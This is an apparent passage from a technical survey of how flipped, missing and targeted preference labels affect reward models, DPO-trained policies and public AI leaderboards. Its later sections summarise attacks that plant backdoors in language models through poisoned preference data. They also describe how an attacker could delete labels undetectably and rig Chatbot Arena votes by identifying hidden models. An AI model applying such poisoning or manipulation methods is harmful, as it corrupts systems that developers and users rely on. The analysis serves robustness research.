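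### Why skipping sometimes beat perfect labels

A perfect label shows which clip is better but not by how much. Suppose an average clip earns 40 points, and the teacher compares two clips of a fallen robot that earn 1 and 2. The perfect teacher always prefers the second, just as it would always prefer a 40-point clip to a 1-point clip. In both cases, the loss keeps falling as the reward model moves the two clips' scores further apart, so the model learns to exaggerate a trivial difference. The skipping teacher leaves out the fallen-robot pair because both clips earn less than 4 points, and the tying teacher labels the clips as equal, which pulls their scores together.

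This explanation fits the results for PEBBLE, where the teacher that skipped queries and the teacher that declared ties did better on the same three tasks, but neither paper tests it. Another result from Lee and colleagues suggests that the number of decisive labels matters less than which pairs they cover. When the algorithm queried the pairs it was most uncertain about, the tying teacher declared more ties than with randomly chosen pairs, yet the four-legged robot earned higher returns.

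Since the skips in B-Pref depend only on the clips, these experiments do not cover labels that are missing not at random.

### How many extra labels make up for the errors

RIME is a version of PEBBLE that filters labels. It trains on a label only if its loss is below a moving threshold, and it reverses a label if the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability below one in a thousand. Cheng and colleagues varied both the number of labels and the flip rate, which allows a rough test of the (1 − 2h)² formula. In the table, N is 500 labels for two-legged walking, 2,000 for four-legged walking and 10,000 for pressing a button.

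| | N labels, 10% flipped | 2N labels, 20% flipped | N labels, 20% flipped | 2N labels, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth at most this many clean labels | 0.64N | 0.72N | 0.36N | 0.32N |
| Two-legged walking | 909 | 894 | 806 | 741 |
| Four-legged walking | 484 | 477 | 400 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 99.9% | 93.4% | 92.2% | 80.0% |

The formula predicts similar scores in the first two columns, and lower scores in the last two that are also similar to each other. The scores in the first two columns are within 7% of each other. In the last two, the dataset with more flips did 8% to 25% worse, which is consistent with the formula because it gives only an upper limit on how useful the labels are. The agreement is rough, since each score is an average of five runs and the standard deviation was as high as 184 on the four-legged robot.

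Filtering helped a lot at high flip rates. With 30% of labels flipped, RIME raised the two-legged robot's return from PEBBLE's 431 to 741. Dropping the labels with the highest loss, up to 30% of the total, raised it to 572. This method resembles the trimming in the last section. With label smoothing, the return was 425. Lee and colleagues also found that smoothing helped very little.

Cheng and colleagues then asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' choices disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 labels. If the disagreements had been random flips, those labels would have carried at most about as much information as four clean ones. Four comparisons seem too few to teach a backflip, so many of the disagreements were probably close calls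 or reasonable differences of opinion.

### Why accuracy can hold while the reward gaps collapse

Reward models for language seem much less sensitive to flipped labels, at least when measured by accuracy, the usual metric. Shen and colleagues trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of the training labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. Models trained on UltraFeedback kept 93% to 95%, and those trained on HH-RLHF kept 79% to 93%.

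These percentages make the damage look small because guessing already gets half the comparisons right. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean an accuracy of about 55%, and the model would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

Accuracy stays high because it depends only on which output scores higher, and with enough data, randomly flipping fewer than 50% of the labels shrinks a reward gap without reversing it. A flip rate of 30%, for example, reduces a gap of 2.2 to 0.7. Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage in their models, whose predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 as the flip rate rose.

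With limited data, the smaller gap is also easier to misjudge. Suppose 25 people compare two outputs and each prefers A with probability 0.75. The majority prefers A 99.7% of the time. If 30% of the votes go missing at random, the majority of the remaining votes still favors A about 99% of the time. If each vote instead has a 30% chance of being flipped, this falls to 85%. Deleting 21 of the 25 votes and breaking any tie with a coin toss would have about the same effect.

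Shen and colleagues also trained on smaller parts of each dataset. On HH-RLHF, models needed only 10% to 25% of the data, depending on the model, to reach 95% of full accuracy. Removing at least three quarters of the labels therefore reduced accuracy by about 5%, while flipping 30% of them reduced it by 7% to 21%. This is consistent with the prediction that flipping 30% of labels does at least as much damage as deleting 84%. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, models needed at least half the data to reach 95% of full accuracy, and flipping 30% of the labels reduced accuracy by 6% to 15%.

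Errors in the test labels hide some of this damage. If a share t of the test labels is wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

$$a_{\text{measured}} = t + (1-2t)\,a$$

Shen and colleagues cite a dataset in which annotators agreed 73% of the time. If every comparison has one right answer and annotators err independently, each is wrong about 16% of the time. A fall in a reward model's true accuracy from 90% to 80% would then appear as a fall from 77% to 70% when tested against these labels. If the training and test labels share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the test may not show the damage at all, because a model that learns the bias scores higher.

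### Why policy losses accelerate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage to the policy instead. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward to label pairs of summaries and pairs of dialogue replies. They then added errors at rates of up to 50% and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter language model on the labels. Their metric was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the true reward scored the trained model's output higher than the starting model's.

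Raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The policy still beat the starting model with 45% of the labels wrong, but not with 50%.

This can be consistent with the (1 − 2h)² formula, even though raising the flip rate from 0% to 10% destroys 36% of the information on an even pair and raising it from 40% to 50% destroys only 4%. Performance usually depends on how many times the dataset doubles, not on how many labels are added. The next table therefore converts each flip rate into the number of times a developer would have to halve a clean dataset to lose as much information.

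| Flip rate | Information left on an even pair | Equivalent halvings of the dataset | Chance that the ideal policy gives the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 0.6 | 99% |
| 20% | 36% | 1.5 | 94% |
| 30% | 16% | 2.6 | 84% |
| 40% | 4% | 4.6 | 69% |
| 45% | 1% | 6.6 | 60% |
| 50% | 0% | no limit | 50% |

If each halving of the data does about the same damage, most of the damage from flipped labels comes at high flip rates. The results from Shen and colleagues roughly support this assumption. On SafeRLHF, doubling the data added 2.4 to 4.7 points of accuracy, so flipping 30% of the labels, which is equivalent to 2.6 halvings, should lower accuracy by about 6 to 12 points. The measured drop was 6% to 15% of peak accuracy. Wu found a drop of only 0.9 points after flipping 10% of the HH-RLHF labels, which also fits because that flip rate is equivalent to less than one halving.

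Flipped labels also shrink the reward gap, so the drift penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. This second cause would remain even with unlimited data. The last column of the table shows its effect when the starting model gives two answers with equal probability, every clean label favors the same one, and the drift penalty is 0.5, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The values in that column fall slowly at first and then faster. The experiments do not separate this effect from the loss of information.

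Strengthening the drift penalty did not reduce the damage, and neither did increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Gao and colleagues also tried deleting the pairs with the smallest true reward gaps. This did not help against random flips, which are equally common on all pairs. It helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. A developer could not expect to do as well, because the filter used the true reward, which is unknown in practice.

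### Converting between noise rates

A noise rate of 50% can mean that half the labels are wrong, which makes the labels useless. It can also mean that random labels have replaced half of the originals. With two outputs to choose from, a random label is right half the time, so only a quarter of all labels are then wrong.

Replacing a share s of the labels at random gives a flip rate of s/2 and leaves at most (1 − s)² of the information, while deleting the same labels leaves 1 − s. At s = 50%, replacement leaves at most a quarter of the information and deletion leaves half. The replaced labels contain no information, so the difference comes from not knowing which ones they are.

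The conversion also depends on the number of options. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset where annotators rate each comparison on a seven-level scale. Three levels favor each output, and the middle one is a tie. A random level therefore reverses a preference with probability 3/7 and turns it into a tie with probability 1/7. The next table applies this conversion to the model's accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

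| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed | Preferences turned into ties | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

When three quarters of the labels are replaced, about a third of the preferences are reversed and the model keeps 86% of its RewardBench accuracy, which is within the range Shen and colleagues found when 30% of labels were flipped. When every label is replaced, 43% of the preferences are reversed and just as many are correct by chance, so the labels contain no information.

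In the experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues, accuracy with 25% random labels matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, though they describe performance as matching the baseline. Some of this drop may be due to shorter training. The noisy models trained for five passes through the data, while the clean RewardBench scores are identical to those in the main experiment, where models trained for eight.

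In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels up or down the scale by one level. Even when they shifted every label, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, slightly higher than with clean labels. They attribute this to the model's ability to learn where one level ends and the next begins. A simpler explanation is that a one-level shift can't reverse a preference, even when applied to every label. At most, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference.

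### How reward grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much a policy can gain from M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If K limits how far the policy can drift from its starting point, the gain in average true reward is at most

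$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm appears because the best of n draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log n) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of these are relevant to a new prompt, so n is about 2pM. The same upper limit holds for clean and noisy labels, since no one could choose better than the best of those responses, even with perfect knowledge of them.

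Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-N selection from up to 8,192 candidates. The highest true reward each model reached closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the results mainly rule out faster growth.

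On the fitted curve, halving the largest dataset loses only about a tenth of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If flipping a fraction h of the labels multiplies their effective number by (1 − 2h)², flipping 30% would lose at least a quarter of that improvement, while deleting 30% would lose about 5%. Aouad and colleagues did not test this directly, but they did train on labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model and found a similar but less regular pattern of growth. Of those labels, 33.6% differed from the clean ones, though the differences represent honest disagreement rather than corruption.

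The smaller datasets also differ from datasets with randomly missing labels. Each prompt always had 300 comparisons, so the dataset of 600 covered just two prompts. Deleting labels evenly across all 1,000 prompts might do less damage, because the reward model would still learn from the full range of topics.

### Removing and flipping the same labels

None of these experiments compares removing a set of labels with flipping the same set in the same reward model. B-Pref comes closest, but its teachers skip and flip different pairs, and the robot's later clips depend on the teachers' earlier answers. Shen and colleagues varied dataset size and flip rate separately.

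A direct test would start with a fixed dataset and a known true reward, such as a large reward model. Researchers would pick a random share of the labels, then train one reward model with those labels deleted and another with them flipped. Both models would start from the same parameters and train for the same number of steps, so that the smaller dataset does not also mean less training. Researchers would compare the models' accuracy on clean test labels, the size of their reward gaps, and the true reward of the resulting policies. Repeating the test with different random choices would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

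Researchers could test many deletion rates to find the one that does as much damage as each flip rate. The formula predicts that flipping 10% of labels should do as much damage as deleting 36% if people are evenly split on each pair, and as much as deleting 61% if nine in ten people prefer the same output. Training a third model with random labels in place of the selected ones would measure how much damage comes from not knowing which labels are bad.

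The researchers should also repeat the test on labels not chosen at random. If they choose only dissenting votes on pairs where most annotators agree, deleting those votes should do nearly as much damage as flipping them.

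## Experiments with targeted and adversarial label errors

Flipping 10% of a dataset's labels at random weakens every preference a little. Flipping the same number of labels that share a feature, such as a topic or a longer preferred answer, can reverse one preference and leave the others nearly intact. Several experiments have varied which labels are wrong, sometimes while holding the share of errors fixed. They show that the choice of labels can matter a great deal, but their results differ on which errors do the most damage.

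### Random flips as a baseline

Wu trained two types of reward model on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The first was DeBERTa-v3-base, a text-reading model with 86 million parameters, and the second was Gemma-2-2B, a text-generating model with 2 billion. Wu trained five copies of DeBERTa and three of Gemma at each flip rate and tested them all on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

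The average reward gap halved at a flip rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy fell more slowly, as the DeBERTa results show.

| Labels flipped at random | Fall in accuracy | Share of the lead over guessing lost | Test pairs ordered differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% | – |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% | 20% |
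| 50% | 17.4 points | all of it | 44% |

The model trained on clean labels was right about 67% of the time, so a fall of 4.5 points removed about a quarter of its lead over guessing. Overall accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels flipped, about 6% of the test pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to chance in training rather than to the flips.

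As the labels became less informative, DeBERTa relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 when 30% of labels were flipped. At 50% flipped, the labels contained no information, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

The formula for a single pair only partly explains the halving points. Random flips should halve a very small gap at a flip rate of 25% and a larger gap at a lower rate, such as 19% for a gap of 2.2. DeBERTa's 16% would fit a gap of about 2.7, but no gap fits Gemma's 33%. Wu took no measurements between 30% and 50%, so Gemma's figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors, but the two models also differ in architecture and training settings.

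In Wu's best-of-N test, the clean reward model scored answers chosen from up to 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts. When the clean model also chose the answers, their scores rose by 0.335 points. When a reward model trained with half its preference labels flipped chose them, the clean model's scores did not improve, even though the flipped-label model's own scores for its choices kept rising with the number of candidates.

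A rising score doesn't show that answers are improving, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, even if the scores are random. A developer who watched only the corrupted model's score would have seen what looked like steady progress. The damage is easy to find when there is a clean model for comparison. A standard paired test detected the effect of flipping 10% of labels in 64% of Wu's comparisons, and of flipping 20% in all of them.

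### Flipping the closest or the clearest pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly eliminated the reward gap in both models, while flipping the largest-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa ordered 40% of the test pairs differently from the clean model after the smallest-margin flips, 23% after the largest-margin flips, and 20% after random flips at the same rate.

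A simple Bradley-Terry model predicts the opposite. Suppose a reward model predicts each pair's reward gap by multiplying the true gap by a single weight, whose correct value is 1. The true gap is 0.2 for a third of the pairs, 1 for another third, and 3 for the rest. The table shows what happens with unlimited data if a third of the labels are flipped or missing.

| Which third of the labels | Weight if they are flipped | Weight if they are missing | Information left if they are missing |
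|---|---|---|---|
| The closest pairs | 0.97 | 1 | 98% |
| A random third | 0.22 | 1 | 67% |
| The clearest pairs | −0.52 | 1 | 34% |

People split 55 to 45 on the closest pairs, so reversing all the votes on those pairs changes little. They split 95 to 5 on the clearest pairs, where reversing the votes gives the model strong evidence for the wrong answer. If all the errors fall on the clearest pairs, the weight reaches zero when about 20% of all labels are wrong.

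Robot experiments by Bukharin and colleagues fit this prediction better than Wu's result does. When they flipped the labels on the clearest quarter of the pairs, ordinary training earned at most 21% of the return from training on the true reward. When they flipped fewer of these labels, it did much better on two of the three robots. A simulated running robot earned 94% of that return with 6% of the labels wrong and 84% with 12.5% wrong, and a four-legged robot earned 88% and 75% at the same error rates.

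An experiment with rankings had a similar result. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) used UltraFeedback, which has four scored answers to each prompt. They corrupted some of the training rankings, either by swapping the two adjacent answers with the closest scores or by moving a lower-ranked answer to first place. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on whole rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. The next table shows how well the model's rankings matched clean ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

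| Share of training rankings corrupted | Closest neighbors swapped | Lower-ranked answer moved to first place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| 40% | 0.348 | 0.321 |
| 100% | 0.322 | 0.103 |

The model kept most of its skill even when every ranking had two near-equal answers swapped, but lost most of that skill when every ranking had an answer falsely moved to first place. A model with 0.6 billion parameters showed the same pattern. However, a swap reverses one of the six pairs in a ranking, while a false move to first place reverses one, two or three. The difference in damage therefore reflects both the number of wrong pairs and how clearly one answer in each pair was better.

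The same experiment tested a loss function that also accounts for the worst possible ranking, which is the reverse of the model's current ranking. Giving that ranking a weight of 5% raised the larger model's score from 0.103 to 0.146 when every ranking had a false winner, but lowered it from 0.362 to 0.347 on clean data. A weight of 10% lowered the score in both cases.

Wu suggests that flips on close pairs do more damage because those pairs contribute most to the learning signal. A correct label does have a larger residual on a close pair, 0.45 at a gap of 0.2 compared with 0.05 at a gap of 3. But flipping the label changes the residual by exactly 1 in both cases, so the residuals do not explain why flips on close pairs would be worse. Wu also does not define the margin used to sort the pairs. If it came from a reward model, it would reflect the model's confidence, which may differ from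 how strongly people agree. The robot and ranking experiments sorted pairs by rewards or ratings that did not come from the model in training, so they are better evidence about close and clear preferences.

### Why the type of noise made no difference in one experiment

In addition to the random errors described in the last section, Gao and colleagues tested two kinds of noise that depend on the true reward gap. At equal error rates, they found no significant difference between the three kinds, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type.

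One simulated labeler picks the better answer with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards and a larger γ means more errors. Another adds Gaussian noise to each reward before comparing them. Both err most often on pairs with similar rewards, but never more than half the time. When γ is set to give 30% errors overall on the summarization task, the first labeler errs 50% of the time on a tie, 36% at a gap of 1, and 5% at a gap of 5.

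The two formulas also have nearly the same shape, so once Gao and colleagues had tuned them to the same overall error rate, both labelers must have made about the same share of errors at every gap. The experiment therefore compared two error patterns rather than three, one with errors spread evenly and one with more errors on close pairs.

Under both patterns, most labels still favor the better output on every kind of pair. Wu instead reversed every label on the closest 30% of pairs, and Bukharin and colleagues did the same on the clearest pairs. The finding that noise type hardly matters therefore doesn't conflict with either result. It applies to hesitant or careless labelers, but not to labelers who are consistently wrong about the same thing.

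### Errors that follow a rule

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random errors with consistent ones, with the same share of labels flipped. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with either random flips or length-based flips that taught it to prefer shorter answers. The table gives accuracy for ordinary DPO and for Dr. DPO, a version designed for noisy labels.

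| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one point, while flipping 10% based on length lowered it by 11.6 points, nearly all of its lead over guessing. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, since DPO was more accurate with 20% of labels flipped based on length than with 10%. But length-based flips did more damage than random flips at every flip rate and for both methods.

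Like biases that labelers share, errors that follow a rule do not cancel out. They also look like a real preference, which may be why Dr. DPO did worse than random guessing once a fifth of the labels followed the false rule.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the errors depend on more of the content. They gave every pair a flip score based on the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text was and the reward gap implied by the policy, then flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a dataset in which the better answer is usually easy to recognize. The win rates in the table compare the trained model with its starting point, as judged by another AI model.

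| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels left the reward model's accuracy at 94% but made the policy worse than its starting model. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% brought accuracy close to guessing, yet the policy's win rate was almost as high as with clean labels. A developer who measured only accuracy would have misjudged the policy in both cases.

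Larger models also became less accurate when Xu and colleagues raised the flip rate on UltraFeedback from 20% to 40%. Accuracy fell from 74% to 65% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 71% to 62% for one with 7 billion.

These results don't show how much worse content-dependent errors are than random ones, because the main experiments include no random flips at the same rates. The fall between 0% and 10% also has more than one possible cause, because the clean UltraFeedback model trained on the full dataset while the others trained on a smaller set without the closest pairs.

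Xu and colleagues propose FA-DPO, which estimates a flip probability ε for each pair from its features. If the policy gives the recorded choice a probability p, the training loss replaces p with (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). When ε is above one half, the label counts as evidence for the opposite choice. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 71% accuracy on UltraFeedback and 99% on HH_Golden.

Errors that follow a rule may therefore be easier to repair than random ones, if the developer knows what the rule depends on. FA-DPO had an advantage in this test because the simulated errors depended partly on length and the method used length to estimate them. The proof that FA-DPO finds the right flip probabilities also assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences correctly, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

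### Poisoned preference data

An attacker can change a model's behavior on one subject by altering far fewer labels than the experiments above did. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on finding safety-related features inside reward models, summarizes two results from 2024. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough for DPO to implant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model behave harmfully when a trigger appears. In the other, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model and get past common defenses. The summary does not give model sizes, so these figures don't show whether larger models are harder to poison.

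The attacks worked because they concentrated their effect on a chosen target, so neither percentage measures average damage. If 0.3% of labels were instead flipped at random, an even pair would keep 98.8% of its information, and probably nobody would notice a difference.

Overall accuracy is almost useless for finding such damage. Suppose 0.3% of the training labels are corrupted, or about 480 in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, and all of them concern one topic. If that topic also accounts for 0.3% of the test pairs, or about 26, a reward model that got all 26 wrong would lose at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. That is less than the standard error from the limited number of test pairs, which is 0.5 points.

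*Best-of-Venom* (2024) confirms this with reward models poisoned to favor a positive or negative view of a particular entity. These models were about as accurate on clean preference pairs as unpoisoned ones. To find the damage, the developer would have to guess the attacker's target and test the reward model on it, or test a great many subjects.

Averages also hide differences between subjects when errors are random. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment with random ratings, safety scores on RewardBench stayed between 74% and 90% in every condition except the one with entirely random labels. Scores for reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more, so a developer who checked only safety would have underestimated the damage.

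Results for DPO may not carry over to reward models. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) derives guarantees for attacks on DPO when the policy's log-odds are linear in known features. Under that condition, flipping a label changes the training gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current parameters. A flip has a similar effect on a reward model's gradient, but a separate stage of training then turns the scores into a policy. The guarantees no longer apply because the resulting policy also depends on that stage's algorithm and drift penalty.

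Measuring the damage therefore requires training a policy as well as a reward model. *RLHFPoison* (2023) uses a publicly available safety dataset of 330,000 pairs to train a reward model and then a policy, once with the original labels and once with poisoned ones, and keeps the rest of the process the same. A third run with those labels deleted instead of poisoned would have shown how much of the damage came from losing the genuine labels and how much from adding false ones.

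### Withholding the same labels

None of these experiments includes such a run. The likely result depends on how the researchers chose the labels.

If experimenters chose which labels to withhold by the size of the true gap between responses, as Bukharin and colleagues chose their pairs, the labels would be missing at random, so the reward model should lose information without becoming biased. In the one-weight example, withholding labels from the third of pairs with the largest gaps leaves the weight at 1 but removes two thirds of the information, while flipping those labels reverses the weight's sign. Withholding labels from the third with the smallest gaps has almost no effect.

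The closest evidence is in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), which trained models with DPO on 5,000 pairs at a time. Subsets with large score differences produced better policies than subsets with small ones. This result agrees with the example, but the paper compared small datasets with each other. The missing experiment would remove each group from a full dataset.

Withholding labels does more harm when they are selected by which answer they favor. Suppose that 55% of all labels favor the longer answer and that some of these are either flipped or withheld. If the affected labels make up 10% of the dataset, flipping them reduces the share favoring the longer answer to 45%, and withholding them reduces it to 50%. If they make up 40%, the shares are 15% and 25%. Withholding therefore biases the data in the same direction as flipping, but the shift in log-odds is only half as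 large in the first case and two thirds as large in the second. The length-based flips of Cho and colleagues probably selected labels in this way, since they created a bias toward short answers, so withholding those labels might also have done serious damage.

Whether corrupted or missing labels do more damage in a poisoning attack depends on the attacker's target. Deleting labels cannot teach a model to respond to a trigger phrase that appears nowhere in the remaining data, so that kind of backdoor requires false or added examples. But deletion can change which position a model favors on a subject where people disagree. If 480 labels on a topic split 60 to 40, an attacker can reverse the majority by flipping 49 of them or deleting 97. Those 97 labels would be 0.06% of a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, and checking whether the remaining labels are genuine would not reveal the deletion.

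## Deleted, forged and altered votes in public rankings of AI models

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous AI models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the AI models by the resulting scores. Its operators have published large sets of these votes, so researchers can delete, add or change votes and recompute the ranking. They can therefore directly compare missing and corrupted labels on the same data, a comparison that the experiments in the last two sections lacked.

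The results apply only partly to reward models. A leaderboard gives each AI model a single score, while a reward model scores every output. One much-studied file from Chatbot Arena contains 57,477 votes on 64 AI models, so each model took part in about 1,800 comparisons on average. An output in a preference dataset often appears in only one. Also, nobody knows the true ranking of the AI models, so these studies measure how easily a ranking changes, not how wrong it is.

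### Finding the votes that decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every combination would take far too long, because the Chatbot Arena file contains about 1.65 billion pairs of votes and even more sets of three or more.

The method first fits scores to all the votes and picks two AI models with close scores, one inside the top group and one outside it. For each vote, it estimates how the gap would change if that vote counted slightly less. It treats a deletion as a larger version of the same change, adds up the estimates and picks the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most. It then refits the scores without those votes to check whether the order changes. For a file of about 50,000 votes, this takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

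They may miss smaller sets of votes, since several votes can matter together even if none stands out alone. Their counts are therefore upper limits on the number of deletions needed.

The two surprising losses to weaker models mentioned earlier came from Chatbot Arena and make up 0.003% of the votes in the file. Deleting them makes the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, swap places, though the paper is inconsistent about which one led originally. In one of the votes, a visitor asked how to package Python code and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13B that broke off mid-sentence. In the other, a student asked for C++ projects and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B that had little to do with C++. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer in both cases. The two votes could be careless clicks or reflect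 unusual tastes.

Upsets like these affect the scores so much because their residuals are large. For the same reason, changing one into a win for the favorite would move the scores only slightly more than deleting it.

### Deletions, flips and additions on the same leaderboards

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended this method to flipped and added votes. The table shows the fewest changes each team found that would replace the top AI model. For added votes, the attacker chooses both the pair and the winner. A dash means the search found no way to replace the top model by adding votes equal to at most 5% of the dataset.

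| Leaderboard | Votes | Deletions (Huang and colleagues) | Deletions (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flips | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | – |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | – |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | – |

On MT-bench, one flip did as much as two deletions, as expected in a close race, where a vote between the top two models has a residual of about 0.5. The table also shows that a single search can mislead. On WebDev Arena, comparing 12 flips with 179 deletions would make a flip look 15 times as damaging, but the other team needed only 18 deletions. On Chatbot Arena, two flips should be enough if both teams treated ties alike, because turning the two upset losses into wins helps the runner-up even more than deleting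 them.

The dashes may also be due more to the search than to the data. In a close race, adding a win for the runner-up over the leader should narrow the gap about as much as deleting one of the leader's wins over the runner-up.

MT-bench was the most robust of these leaderboards, since changing its leader required deleting 2.7% of the votes. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and 58 expert-level labelers, mostly graduate students. However, it also compares only six AI models, and the size of the lead matters a great deal. After the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model from Chatbot Arena, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of two. It took 63 after they removed the second- to fifth-placed models.

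Basketball results also suggest that bad labels are not the main cause. Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top-ranked team, even though the recorded winners are almost always correct. A ranking can therefore depend on a few results even if all of them are correct.

### Worst-case deletion is not ordinary missingness

Accidental loss is very unlikely to remove exactly the two most influential votes. Huang and colleagues also deleted a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials. On Chatbot Arena, where 1% is about 575 votes, the same AI model stayed on top in 77 trials. When they deleted 0.1% of the votes, it stayed on top in 97. On each of the other leaderboards and sports datasets, the leader stayed on top in all 100 trials with 1% deleted.

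In the experiments by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, thirty random changes to the Chatbot Arena file also barely affected the overall ranking. Thirty carefully chosen deletions reversed the order of about six of the 2,016 pairs of AI models, and thirty carefully chosen flips reversed about 15. Random errors must be far more numerous to do visible damage. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two AI models by up to five places.

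The ranking is fragile partly because it treats a tiny lead as a real one. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that count AI models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. Under those ranks, changing which models tied for first took 29 deletions instead of two. That is still only 0.05% of the votes, because confidence intervals account for random variation but not for someone choosing which votes to remove.

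### Forging votes on a live website

An attacker who can only add votes has a harder task than these searches suggest, because Chatbot Arena chooses the pairs at random and hides the models' names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a way to identify the hidden models. The attacker picks a prompt that different models answer differently, collects sample answers and trains a simple classifier on the words they contain. With well-chosen prompts, this identified most target models with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for the target whenever it appears and skips the other pairs.

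In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, 381 rigged votes moved the lowest-ranked AI model from 129th place to 125th. Moving another model from fifth place to first took 3,127. The low-ranked model needed fewer rigged votes because it had only 2,443 genuine ones, compared with 47,703 for the other. But even the smaller attack required about 24,000 prompts, because the target model rarely appeared. The website's operators knew of no real attempts at the time.

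Logins, limits on votes per account and tests that block bots make forgery harder, but they don't stop an insider from altering stored votes or genuine visitors from leaving without voting.

### How a bet can measure resistance to bad votes

In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) calculate how many bad votes a claim such as "A is better than B" can withstand, no matter which votes are bad. They do not search for damaging votes.

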